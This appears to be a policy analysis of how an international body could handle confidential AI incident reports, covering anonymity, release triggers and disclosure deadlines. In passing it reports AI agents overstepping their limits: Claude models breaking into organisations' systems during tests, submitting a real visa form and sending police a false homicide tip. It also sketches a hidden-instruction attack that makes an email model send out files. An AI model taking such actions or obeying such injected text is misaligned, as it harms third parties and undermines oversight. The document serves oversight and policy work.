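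So someone other than the reporting state has to check the marks. Accascina argues similarly that under SAFE, the organisation involved should be able to correct errors and point out concrete risks, but should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. In this scheme, the secretariat could challenge a mark and ask for a better reason. It could also publish a yearly figure for the share of fields closed across all members. Publishing the share for each country would put more pressure on secretive governments, but it might lead them to send fewer reports.

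### When officials close too little

Naming the enclosure software in the public summary on 8 April would be the opposite mistake, because attackers would have six days to look for the faulty setting in other developers' test systems before a fix was available.

Security researchers have made this mistake in good faith. In June 2021 a team at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, published working attack code for a flaw in the Windows printing service because it believed Microsoft had already fixed it. Microsoft had fixed only a similar one. The team removed the code within hours, but others had copied it, and Microsoft took about a week to start releasing an emergency fix.

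A secretariat could reduce this risk by publishing technical detail only after the maker of the affected product has confirmed the repair. For AI models, it might need confirmation from several developers, because one developer's repair does not fix another developer's model with the same flaw.

Putting an annex detail in the member-only report would also be a mistake, though a smaller one, because any of dozens of governments could leak it. That report should therefore omit the software's name until the repair is available, even though every reader is an official.

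### Open or closed by default

The default applies when an official is too busy or unsure to mark a report. If reports are open by default, the public learns the name of the software before it is repaired, whereas a closed default leaves the public with no information. Closing reports by default looks safer because the body can publish later but cannot take a publication back. However, it may never publish, since somebody has to find the time to reopen an old file.

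Executive Order 13526 bars American officials from classifying information if they have significant doubt about the need, and requires them to choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about the level. Under Accascina's rule for SAFE, reports would be confidential and lessons would be public, with only narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited exceptions.

Wei and Heim give a reason for setting different defaults within one report. Information about security weaknesses can help attackers, whereas information about safety hazards is critical to learning. In the invented incident, the agent's belief that a real server was part of its exercise is a safety lesson that every developer should hear, while the faulty setting is a security weakness. The month, the type of system, the harm and the state of the repair could therefore be open by default, and the components, settings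 and logs closed. For the cause, a general description should be open and the details closed.

A company can patch a faulty setting in ordinary software, but retraining a model may only make an unsafe behaviour rarer. A prompt that triggers the behaviour might stay dangerous for years, so some details in the technical annex could stay confidential for much longer than a software company would need.

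The case for keeping reports confidential by default is strongest for near misses that only the developer knows about. In the earlier model of a company's decision, a one-in-ten chance of being recognised in a public summary would stop the developer from reporting. The body could therefore describe several near misses together, for instance once a quarter.

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that somebody who knows the rules for publication could file invented reports and use them to work out the real ones from such combined figures. If a summary covered five near misses and a rival company had filed four of them, the rival could subtract its own reports from the totals to get the figures for the fifth. A body that accepted reports only from governments would be harder to deceive, because the rival would first have to get a national contact point to accept its invented reports.

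### Marking each field

All of this assumes that officials mark the confidentiality of each part of a report separately. If they marked only whole documents, they would withhold an entire report because of one sensitive detail. Suppose each of the 29 fields in the OECD's reporting framework had a 10% chance of containing something sensitive, independently of the others. About 95% of reports (1 − 0.9²⁹) would have at least one sensitive field, and officials would withhold all of those reports if they marked whole documents, but only 10% of the fields if they marked fields separately. Even with a 2% chance per field, they would withhold 44% of reports by marking whole documents.

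These figures are illustrative and exaggerate the difference. Sensitive details tend to occur together, mostly in the description of the cause and in the supporting material, so more reports would have no sensitive field than the figures show. But the reports readers could learn the most from are likely to contain such details, and they would be the first to close.

Executive Order 13526 already requires American officials to show which portions of a classified document are classified, at what level, and which are not. An AI body that used the OECD's framework would have to add a mark and a reason to each field.

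A drawback of field marking is that officials make more decisions and therefore more mistakes. If a report has 29 fields, each with a 10% chance of being sensitive, and officials overlook 1% of sensitive fields, about 3% of reports would go out with a detail that should have been closed. A body that received 80 reports a year, roughly the nuclear system's recent average, would release two or three such reports annually. A second reader who caught half of the mistakes would reduce that to about one.

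The second reader should also look at the open fields together. American officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. An AI body would need the same power, because a summary that gave a month, a country and a type of ministry could be enough to identify the victim even if the name was left out.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to cover several reports. A report might then say "government server", which would cover many victims, instead of "fisheries ministry", which might cover only one. Broad categories lose information that engineers need, so they suit the public summary better than the member-only report or the technical annex. They would also save work, because officials could pick a category from a list instead of writing a second, safer version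 of the text.

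## Can developers be kept anonymous?

Developers are much harder to keep anonymous than government offices, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Broad wording can hide a fisheries ministry among thousands of other offices. A public summary can usually protect the employee who reported an incident, and often the organisation that suffered it, but it can hide the developer only by omitting most of what makes the incident worth reading about.

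### Whose name, and why hide it?

The case for anonymity is strongest for employees. They can lose their jobs for reporting, and readers lose almost nothing by not knowing their names, since an engineer elsewhere can fix the same fault without knowing who noticed it. Ireland's whistleblower law, in the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), forbids anyone who receives a report to disclose the reporter's identity without explicit consent, except to people who need it to handle the report. The ban also covers information that would reveal who the reporter is. That matters in an AI laboratory, where perhaps five people saw a test go wrong and their manager could recognise the reporter from one detail.

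The affected organisation has usually done nothing wrong, and publishing its name shows attackers whose defences failed. This reason for withholding the name weakens once the organisation has repaired its systems. The organisation may still be embarrassed, but that is a poor reason for secrecy if it is a public body that lost citizens' data.

States fear how other states will react to their reports. South Africa, for example, faced travel bans after it reported the omicron variant. But the other members need to know which government sent a report so they can ask it questions, which means a state can be anonymous only to the public.

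Developers fear that being named will bring lawsuits and lost customers. A careless company arguably ought to bear some of those losses, so anonymity is justified only if it leads developers to report events they would otherwise conceal.

Revealing one of these identities can help reveal another. For example, if there were eight frontier developers, five American and three Chinese, a summary that mentioned a Chinese developer would leave only three candidates.

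### How European aviation removes names

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) shows how a reporting system can protect some of these identities and not others. It requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and other staff to report significant safety events within 72 hours, normally to their employer, who then has another 72 hours to inform the authorities.

The regulation defines two degrees of de-identification. "Disidentified" information no longer contains personal data such as names and addresses, but it can still name the airline. "Anonymisation" also removes the names of organisations and any detail that could reveal who the reporter or a third party was.

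National databases of aviation incident reports in the EU must not contain personal details. Aviation regulators and accident investigators throughout the EU can search a shared database, so they may well learn which airline was involved. A company on the list of interested parties can request information about its own equipment or operations. It receives information about other companies' equipment or operations only in aggregated or anonymised form, unless it justifies in writing why it needs more. Each country publishes a yearly review with anonymised totals, trends and the action taken, and may also publish individual reports in anonymised form.

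Removing a pilot's name from a database doesn't protect the pilot from an airline that knows who was flying. The regulation therefore also relies on "just culture", under which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report. Subject to their criminal law, governments may not start proceedings over inadvertent breaches they know about only from a report.

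Pustozerova and colleagues cite the regulation as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with not punishing the reporter, and suggest a similar approach for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. The comparison is only partly right, because the AI Act's duty falls on companies, whereas just culture protects people. Its definition fits an engineer who made an honest mistake in setting up a test well, but not a company that saved money on isolating its test computers.

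The aviation regulation gives companies some protection by barring authorities from using the reports to attribute blame or liability, but it still lets authorities take any action that safety requires. Splitting AI reports into a public summary and a member-only report, and limiting how governments can use the member-only report, would treat developers in much the same way.

### Three facts are enough

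The fewer developers a report could be about, the easier it is to identify the one whose name was left out. A bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates, so identifying one out of N takes log₂ N bits. For eight developers that is three bits, so three independent facts that each halve the list of candidates are enough to identify the developer.

Suppose readers learn from a summary that a model at the highest capability level exceeded its limits during a cybersecurity test in March. They can use product announcements and published safety documents to tell roughly which of eight developers each fact fits.

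| Fact in the summary | Developers it fits | Developers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model was at the highest capability level | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| The developer was testing a new model in March | A, B, E, F | A, B |
| The developer runs this type of cybersecurity test | A, C, E, G | A |

In practice, clues can overlap, and some reveal more than others. If the developers with the strongest models are also the ones that run this type of test, knowing both facts reveals no more than knowing one. But if only one company was testing a new model in March, the month alone identifies it.

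The candidates are also rarely equally likely. If readers believe that one company causes half of all incidents and the other seven share the rest equally, identifying the company takes only about 2.4 bits of information on average. Someone who always guessed that company would be right half the time without any clues. A chemical plant is much harder to identify, since finding one among 4,096 would take twelve facts that each halved the number of candidates.

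A secretariat that applied the aviation definition of anonymisation strictly would have to delete all three facts, because together they let readers infer the developer's name. Readers of the summary would then learn only that an AI system exceeded its limits at some point during the year, which is too little to be useful.

Outsiders can also identify a developer without using the summary. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the laboratory Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Education Department's website and tentatively linked the agents responsible to OpenAI.

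### The visa form

Affected organisations can also give away the developer's name. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude models that had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites. It left those organisations unnamed because some had asked it to, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. In one case, a model submitted the visa form instead of its practice copy, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives no detail that points to a particular agency.

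The anonymity did not last. A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had used the department's website, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. UA.News reports that an official also gave the months in which this happened. Philadelphia's police department published its own account of a false homicide tip from a Claude model.

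Nobody broke a promise, because an organisation is free to give up its own anonymity. Speaking also let the State Department reassure people that its systems were not compromised. But both agencies named Anthropic, so either statement would have exposed the company if it had been the one trying to stay anonymous.

A developer can stay anonymous only as long as every organisation its model affected keeps quiet. An international body could ask them to, but a police department that answers to a city's residents would probably refuse. Anonymity is easier to maintain for near misses inside a laboratory, where confidentiality matters most, because no outsider was affected who might disclose the incident.

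### Letting the affected organisation choose

OpenAI already lets organisations affected by its incidents decide whether to be named, The Straits Times reported. This is a sensible default for a public summary, because the affected organisation is best placed to know whether its defences are repaired. A secretariat could do the same by asking the organisation through its national contact point. The White House's Super Intelligence Force instead demanded full transparency towards the public, according to TVN24, although some of those affected had asked not to be named.

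The choice can be abused. A ministry might stay anonymous to hide its own poor security from the people whose data it lost. A company that depends on the developer's products might stay silent to please the developer.

Keeping victims anonymous also makes a developer's account harder to check. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. It named Irregular, the outside company whose test environment was involved, but not the three organisations, so journalists could not ask them whether the account was complete. The affected organisation's choice about being named should therefore apply only to the public summary. The member-only report would still name it, so that other governments could ask it whether the account was complete.

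### What it costs to blur the facts

A secretariat that wants to hide the developer's identity can make a summary vaguer or publish it differently. In the example with eight developers, replacing "March" with the year would leave A and C as candidates. Omitting the type of test as well would leave four candidates, but engineers at another company would no longer know to check their cybersecurity tests.

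Pustozerova and colleagues mention protecting published figures with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether any one report is included. With a typical setting (Laplace noise and a privacy parameter of 1), a published count is off by about one report on average. That hardly matters for a count of 80, but it makes a count of one meaningless, and the most serious incidents will have the lowest counts.

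Delaying publication doesn't by itself keep a developer anonymous. A reader in 2029 can still look up which companies had the strongest models in March 2027, so the secretariat would have to leave out the date too. Delay does reduce the harm of being recognised, because the developer may have withdrawn the model by then, but other developers may repeat the mistake in the meantime.

The secretariat could also describe several incidents together. A summary of five near misses might state that three involved the most capable models and four happened during tests, without showing which facts belong to the same incident. If each incident were equally likely to come from any of the eight developers, a given developer would have a 49% chance of being in the batch (1 − (7/8)⁵). Batching hides the details of a developer's incident better than it hides whether the developer had one. It also hides the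 connection between cause and harm, which other engineers most need to understand. At one near miss a month, a batch would take five months to fill.

Yearly totals, like those in the EU's aviation reviews or California's planned anonymised summaries, protect developers best but are the least informative. They can show that near misses are becoming more common, but not why.

#### Pseudonyms

Unlike these methods, a stable pseudonym would let the public see whether one company is responsible for most incidents. If "Developer 4" appeared in six of ten summaries, customers and legislators would know that one developer had a persistent problem, and could press the secretariat or the developers for an explanation.

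But a pseudonym also lets readers combine clues from different reports. Suppose each summary is vague enough to rule out only half of the eight developers. One summary leaves four candidates, but three summaries with the same pseudonym can leave only one if their clues are independent. The developer with the most incidents would be the easiest to identify, and would also have the strongest reason to stop reporting. If a newspaper identified "Developer 4" in one case, readers could link that developer to every other case under the same pseudonym.

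Changing the pseudonyms every year would limit the damage, but it would also hide patterns that last longer than a year. It would be safer for the secretariat to keep the pseudonyms to itself and publish only how many developers had reported the same type of fault more than once.

### Should the public know the name?

Developers have more reason to isolate their test computers properly if they expect to be named in incident reports. Naming them also lets customers, such as a hospital choosing between two AI products, take the incident into account. It is fairer to the other developers too, because an anonymous report about a frontier model puts all eight frontier developers under suspicion.

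Customers need to know the model and version as well as the developer's name. A developer sells several models, and a hospital has to know whether the one it uses has the fault. IT Brew reports that few of the disclosures Manifold Security counted gave the exact model and version. Naming the developer without the version would harm its reputation and still leave customers unsure what to do.

The main argument against naming developers is that it may discourage reports, probably most of all from the most careful companies. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in every 47,000 runs. A company that found one break-in in 1,000 runs would have a far higher rate, but it would look safer on a public list of names because it had reported one break-in rather than three. A company that reviewed no runs would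 have no break-ins listed. If the body published names, it would also need to publish how many runs each developer had reviewed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents under their own names in 2026, so developers evidently do not always need anonymity. But both companies chose what to disclose and how to describe it, which they could not do if an international body published the names.

As a compromise, the body could withhold a developer's name at first and publish it if the developer conceals an incident or keeps having the same kind of incident. The case for naming developers that conceal incidents is strong, because it makes concealment riskier without making honest reporting riskier. The body would need to distinguish hiding an incident from failing to notice it. Claude sent the false tip to Philadelphia's police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28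 September. The company told the police by 9 October. The police called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but nearly all of it passed before Anthropic knew. Slow detection may deserve criticism, but a rule against concealment should count only the time after discovery.

Naming developers after repeated incidents is riskier. If a second report automatically made a developer's name public, a developer that had reported one near miss would have a strong reason to hide the next, as in the earlier model of a company's decision. Naming should therefore not depend on the number of reports. It could apply only when the same fault causes another incident after the developer has told the secretariat that it fixed the fault. A company that kept reporting new faults would then stay unnamed.

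The aviation regulation's exceptions suggest another reason to name a developer. Staff lose their protection for wilful misconduct, or for a severe and obvious disregard of risk that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A developer that knowingly ran a dangerous agent without safeguards could lose its anonymity on the same basis, even if this was its first incident and it reported it promptly.

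## When should a restricted report be made public, and who decides?

An international body might at first withhold a developer's name, a technical annex or other information, and release it later. An annex can become harmless once users have repaired the flaw it describes, but if nobody repairs the flaw, other people may urgently need to see the annex. The body therefore needs release triggers, meaning conditions under which it must or may share restricted information more widely, and somebody with the authority to apply them.

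### Warning people without publishing

A body can warn the people an incident affects without publishing anything. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that putting customers' safety first often means contacting a product's users before telling the public. OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach and, Fischer and Presta report, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. A duty to warn those affected should therefore start with the first credible evidence, whether or not any trigger for releasing the report has been met.

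Private warnings work only if somebody knows whom to warn, but the developer of a model that anyone can download has no list of the companies running it. Private warnings can also leak. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking, a warning to 200 companies would have an 87% chance of leaking.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally refuses to share its unpublished reports with other affected organisations. It found that sharing reports this way raised the risk of leaks, slowed repairs and led to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The restricted technical annex would face the same problems if its list of named engineers grew long.

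### What could trigger release

| Trigger | What it protects | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication would reduce a danger to others | People who still run the faulty system and whom nobody can warn individually | A government exaggerates the danger to embarrass a rival's developer |
| The fix is complete | Users, who can repair their systems before attackers learn the details | The developer never declares the fix complete, or declares it too early |
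| A fixed date arrives | The public's access to reports that officials would otherwise forget | The developer delays the repair and then asks for more time because the flaw is still open |
| Somebody else has published the facts | The public's ability to check an incomplete account | Someone leaks one passage in order to force out the rest |
| The reporter has made a false public statement | People who would rely on that statement | Rivals search for trivial errors, and developers stop saying anything in public |
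| The reporter consents | The trust of companies and states that report | The reporter never consents, or consents only to flattering passages |

The danger trigger has a recent legal precedent in Article 17 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products containing software. The article lets a national cybersecurity team tell the public about a severe incident when needed to prevent or contain it. The team must consult the manufacturer first, and can require the manufacturer to make the announcement. An AI body could make the trigger harder to abuse by asking what readers could do with the information. If they could protect themselves by switching off a feature, the body should publish that advice and keep the details of the attack restricted.

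A developer's false public statement also justifies only a limited release. Suppose a developer tells journalists that its agent copied no personal data, but its restricted report lists 60 people whose addresses the agent copied. The secretariat could publish that number without releasing the logs. Similarly, if a newspaper publishes part of a report, the secretariat could confirm or correct the published facts and keep the annex confidential.

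A restricted report should have a fixed publication date, which the body can bring forward if the developer, the reporting state and the affected organisation consent. If publication always required all three to agree, any one of them could block it indefinitely.

### Deadlines in software security

Software researchers already combine several of these triggers. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said AI incidents needed norms similar to those for software flaws, according to The Straits Times.

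Project Zero's version has precise deadlines:

- The vendor normally has 90 days to release a fix.
- If it meets the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it.
- A vendor that commits to a fix within the following 14 days can get an extension, but publication still comes no later than day 120.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.
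- If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details without waiting any longer.

Under these rules, the details of a flaw reported on 1 March would become public on 20 April if the vendor fixed it on 21 March, or on 30 May if the vendor did nothing.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced its flaw reports within about a week of making them, without describing the flaws. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often passes from one company to another before it reaches users, and the second company may be slow to include it. AI has similar supply chains, because many companies build products on a model that another company trained.

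Project Zero had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to a total of 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that many companies had to address together. A weakness that several developers' models share could need similar treatment. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, notes that existing disclosure infrastructure lacks precedents for many cases specific to machine learning. The paper points to Vultron, a formal protocol for coordinating disclosure among many vendors.

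Retraining may make a model's unsafe behaviour rarer without eliminating it, so an AI body would also have to agree with the developer in advance on how to test for the behaviour and what failure rate would count as a fix.

Even a good fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, who compare the old and new software to see what changed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could turn public browser fixes into working attacks within hours. Withholding a report for 30 days after a fix therefore hides less from attackers than it used to, although users still need that time to install the fix.

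### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Deadlines probably make vendors repair flaws faster, but the evidence is better for the threat of publication in general than for any particular number of days. For more than a decade before Google set deadlines, its researchers let vendors choose when flaws would be disclosed. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws reported under the deadline set by Google's Project Zero before the details were published. This is Google's own account, and its reports are unusually detailed and hard for a vendor to ignore.

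The average repair time for Project Zero's reports fell from about 80 days to 52 over three years, according to Schoen (2022). But the deadline was 90 days throughout, so something else must have contributed to the improvement.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that publicly disclosing a software flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016) reanalysed the same data and found that, without adjustments, public flaws took longer to be fixed than undisclosed ones. One possible reason is that researchers kept the most serious flaws private and vendors repaired those first.

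After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that vendors took 35% longer to fix privately disclosed flaws. That figure is unreliable, partly because the model fits the data poorly. A positive coefficient in the model should mean a faster repair, as it does for severe flaws and open-source software, and the average coefficient for private disclosure is also positive. This would mean that vendors fixed privately disclosed flaws faster, unless the blog described the variable backwards.

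More recent figures suggest that vendors use most of their allotted time. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for a repair. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median repair took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Project Zero allows 90 days and gets faster repairs, though the two programmes report different flaws to different vendors.

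A publication deadline won't get flaws fixed if nobody has time to fix them. By November 2026, according to the same paper, outside software maintainers had fixed only 165 of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly. Programmes that selected their reports carefully had 58% to 94% of them fixed. An international body should therefore check and combine reports before it sets a deadline running, especially if small companies or volunteers must fix the flaws.

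Long deadlines are also becoming riskier. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. AI tools may have raised that rate. The number of flaws published from January to October more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, and 70% of the credits for finding them went to people with no previous credits.

### Who decides when a government objects?

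Suppose companies in 30 countries have downloaded an AI model to sort their e-mail. A hidden instruction in a message can make the model send a company's files to a stranger. The developer tells its government, which reports the flaw to the secretariat. The developer repairs the copy on its own servers within 20 days, but the downloaded copies keep the flaw until their owners replace them, and nobody knows who all the owners are.

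By day 100, thieves have used the flaw in two other countries. The secretariat wants to publish the model's version number, advice to replace that version, and a safe test. The reporting state objects because its tax office still runs the old version. It may also have an unstated reason, such as its intelligence agency finding the flaw useful.

#### The reporting state

If the reporting state decides, the warning stays unpublished and thieves can keep stealing files abroad. But a government that controls publication has less to fear from sending a report, and some governments are already used to such control. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that China requires vendors to tell a ministry about flaws within two days and forbids researchers from publishing details before a fix exists.

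The Cyber Resilience Act offers a compromise. When attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, the manufacturer reports it to one national cybersecurity team, which must pass the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. The European Commission's rules let that team delay on cybersecurity grounds in exceptional circumstances, but only for as long as strictly necessary. The team must immediately tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, why it is withholding the report and when it will share it, according to Springlex's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform*. ENISA can normally still read the report during the delay.

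In the e-mail case, the reporting state would have to explain to an agency that had read the report why the state's tax office needed more than 100 days to replace a model. The embarrassment might be enough to end the delay. But these EU rules govern sharing between authorities, not publication, and ENISA cannot overrule a team that insists on waiting.

#### The secretariat's head

The head of the secretariat would already have read the report and could publish the warning the same day. WHO's Director-General has comparable authority to declare an emergency over a state's objections. But the head depends on governments for the body's budget and perhaps for a second term, so might overrule Portugal more readily than the United States or China. Even a head with clear authority may hesitate. In January 2020, WHO's Director-General waited a week after his expert committee split over Covid-19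 before declaring an emergency.

#### A vote of the members

A vote would give publication more legitimacy, but delegates would need details of the flaw to vote sensibly, so more people would learn about it before it was fixed. Governments would also trade votes, and those whose companies were not exposed to the flaw would have little reason to offend the reporting state by voting to publish. If publication required the votes of two-thirds of a body's 37 members, 13 governments could block it by abstaining.

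Members could instead vote on whether to stop a release. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection that one state demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. An objecting government would have to find allies quickly, though the rule is untested because no state has ever demanded such an inspection.

#### An independent panel

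A small panel of engineers, lawyers and former officials could question the tax office's timetable and set a date for publication. The closest American precedent, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, hears appeals when agencies refuse to declassify documents. It has released at least some material in most of the cases it has decided, which suggests that the agencies had withheld too much. But its members are senior government officials, and some people have waited years for a decision. An AI panel would need members who serve a single fixed term and can meet within days.

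The panel is the best judge of a disputed annex, but it is too slow for an emergency. The secretariat's head could publish the version number and the advice at once, and the panel could decide within ten days whether to release the test and the cause. This arrangement is an inference from other fields, and no government has proposed it for AI. The body would probably receive fewer reports, since a state that knows it can be overruled has less reason to send the most damaging ones.

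### The case against closed reporting

The people most exposed to an AI failure are usually patients, customers and ordinary citizens, who cannot read a restricted report. The developers and governments that can read it often have reasons to keep the failure quiet. A closed system lets them report an incident properly without informing the people at risk. It could even be worse than having no system, because ministers could cite confidentiality to avoid questions they would otherwise have to answer. Outsiders also could not judge whether the secrecy was making anyone safer, because they would not have access to the evidence.

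Even rival governments may keep the same failure quiet. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The CIA learned of the accident within a few years but did not tell the public. Most people in the West first heard of it in 1976, from the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev. Critics suspected that the CIA wanted to protect the American nuclear industry, although protecting its sources would also explain its silence.

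Current law does little to help people affected by AI incidents. Fischer and Presta note that the main American computer crime law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent acting on its own. They also found that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition in the state reporting laws. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported.

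#### Publishing counts and overdue cases

An international body could publish how many reports it holds and how long each has been restricted. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page shows how much can be published without technical detail. In early November 2026 it listed more than 40 unfixed flaws by vendor, product and deadline, along with six that were overdue. Five of the six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest had been open since March.

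A list like this puts pressure on whoever is late, even if that is the organisation publishing it. But an AI body's list would put much less pressure on developers unless it named them, and naming them would end their anonymity. Counts also leave out anything the body never received.

#### Auditing what officials withhold

Outside auditors could read a random sample of reports and check whether officials had good reasons for each restriction. The sample does not need to be large. If officials had wrongly restricted something in 10% of reports, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such report.

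An audit would discourage officials from restricting everything out of caution. It would not reveal incidents that developers or states had kept to themselves, and the auditors could not publish the restricted passages that supported their findings. If governments chose the auditors, the public might not believe them. The independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses that GovAI calls for could reveal some of what an audit would miss, because investigators could look beyond the developer's report.

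#### Access for researchers

Kolt and colleagues would admit independent experts only if they had relevant expertise and could keep the information secure. The EU already has a related scheme for social media under its Digital Services Act, which lets national regulators approve researchers to study risks to society using non-public data from large platforms. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, and the platform does not choose them.

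Approved researchers could find patterns in restricted AI incident reports that busy officials miss. But the researchers might hesitate to criticise the body that can withdraw their access. Readers could not check a paper based on restricted reports, so they would have to trust both the researcher and whoever approved the researcher.

#### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees can reveal that a report is false or that an incident was never reported, which counts of reports and an audit cannot do. They need a safe way to report to someone outside their chain of command, such as the independent panel. This protection should extend to the secretariat's staff, because national whistleblower laws generally don't cover employees of international organisations.

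A dispute at the OPCW shows how hard it can be to tell whistleblowing from a breach of confidentiality. In 2019, internal documents appeared online that challenged the OPCW's finding about a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Investigators concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Their supporters called them whistleblowers, but the Director-General disagreed and said they had refused to accept that the evidence did not support their views. Outsiders without the full evidence could not easily decide who was right. Whistleblower protection would not settle such a dispute, but an independent panel that both sides trusted might.

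### The reports as a target

Anyone who stole the body's files could learn which flaws were still unfixed, which organisations were vulnerable and what each government had admitted. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, published on cyberresilienceact.eu, calls the EU's new register of exploited flaws "an extraordinary target". An AI body's files could be as valuable, and AI agents capable of breaking into them already exist.

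The body can limit the damage from a theft by holding less information. Suppose it receives 80 reports a year, each with a technical annex. If it kept every annex, a thief could take 800 after ten years. If it returned each annex to the reporting state after 100 days, it would hold only about 22 at a time. It could keep the general cause of each incident for simple searches and a digital fingerprint of each annex for later checks. But engineers looking for a subtle pattern across old incidents would have to ask many governments for the details, and some would refuse.

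Hackers have broken into international organisations through ordinary security weaknesses. In 2012 a group published the contact details of experts who worked with the IAEA, taken from an old server that the agency had shut down. In 2019 intruders entered dozens of United Nations servers in Geneva and Vienna through a flaw that already had a fix. The UN did not tell the public, or most of the staff whose data was at risk, until *The New Humanitarian* revealed the break-in in January 2020. Because the UN has legal immunity, no data protection authority could fine it. The founding agreement of an AI body should therefore require it to disclose thefts of its own data by a set deadline.

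Member states are also among the likely attackers. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters, while the organisation was analysing the nerve agent used in Salisbury. The men had diplomatic passports, so the Netherlands expelled them instead of prosecuting them, and Russia remained a member of the OPCW.

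The consequences can be more serious when a member misuses its access. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover in the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, but the disclosure seemed to confirm its complaints and further discredited the inspection commission. The United States faced no formal penalty, but the Security Council replaced the commission that December. The new commission employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments, and they did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

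These cases suggest that sanctions are weakest against the states most able to steal information. They are weaker evidence of how a leak affects later reporting. States kept sending the OPCW their yearly declarations after the 2018 and 2019 cases, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to. If an AI body relied on voluntary reports, its members could stop reporting after a serious leak.
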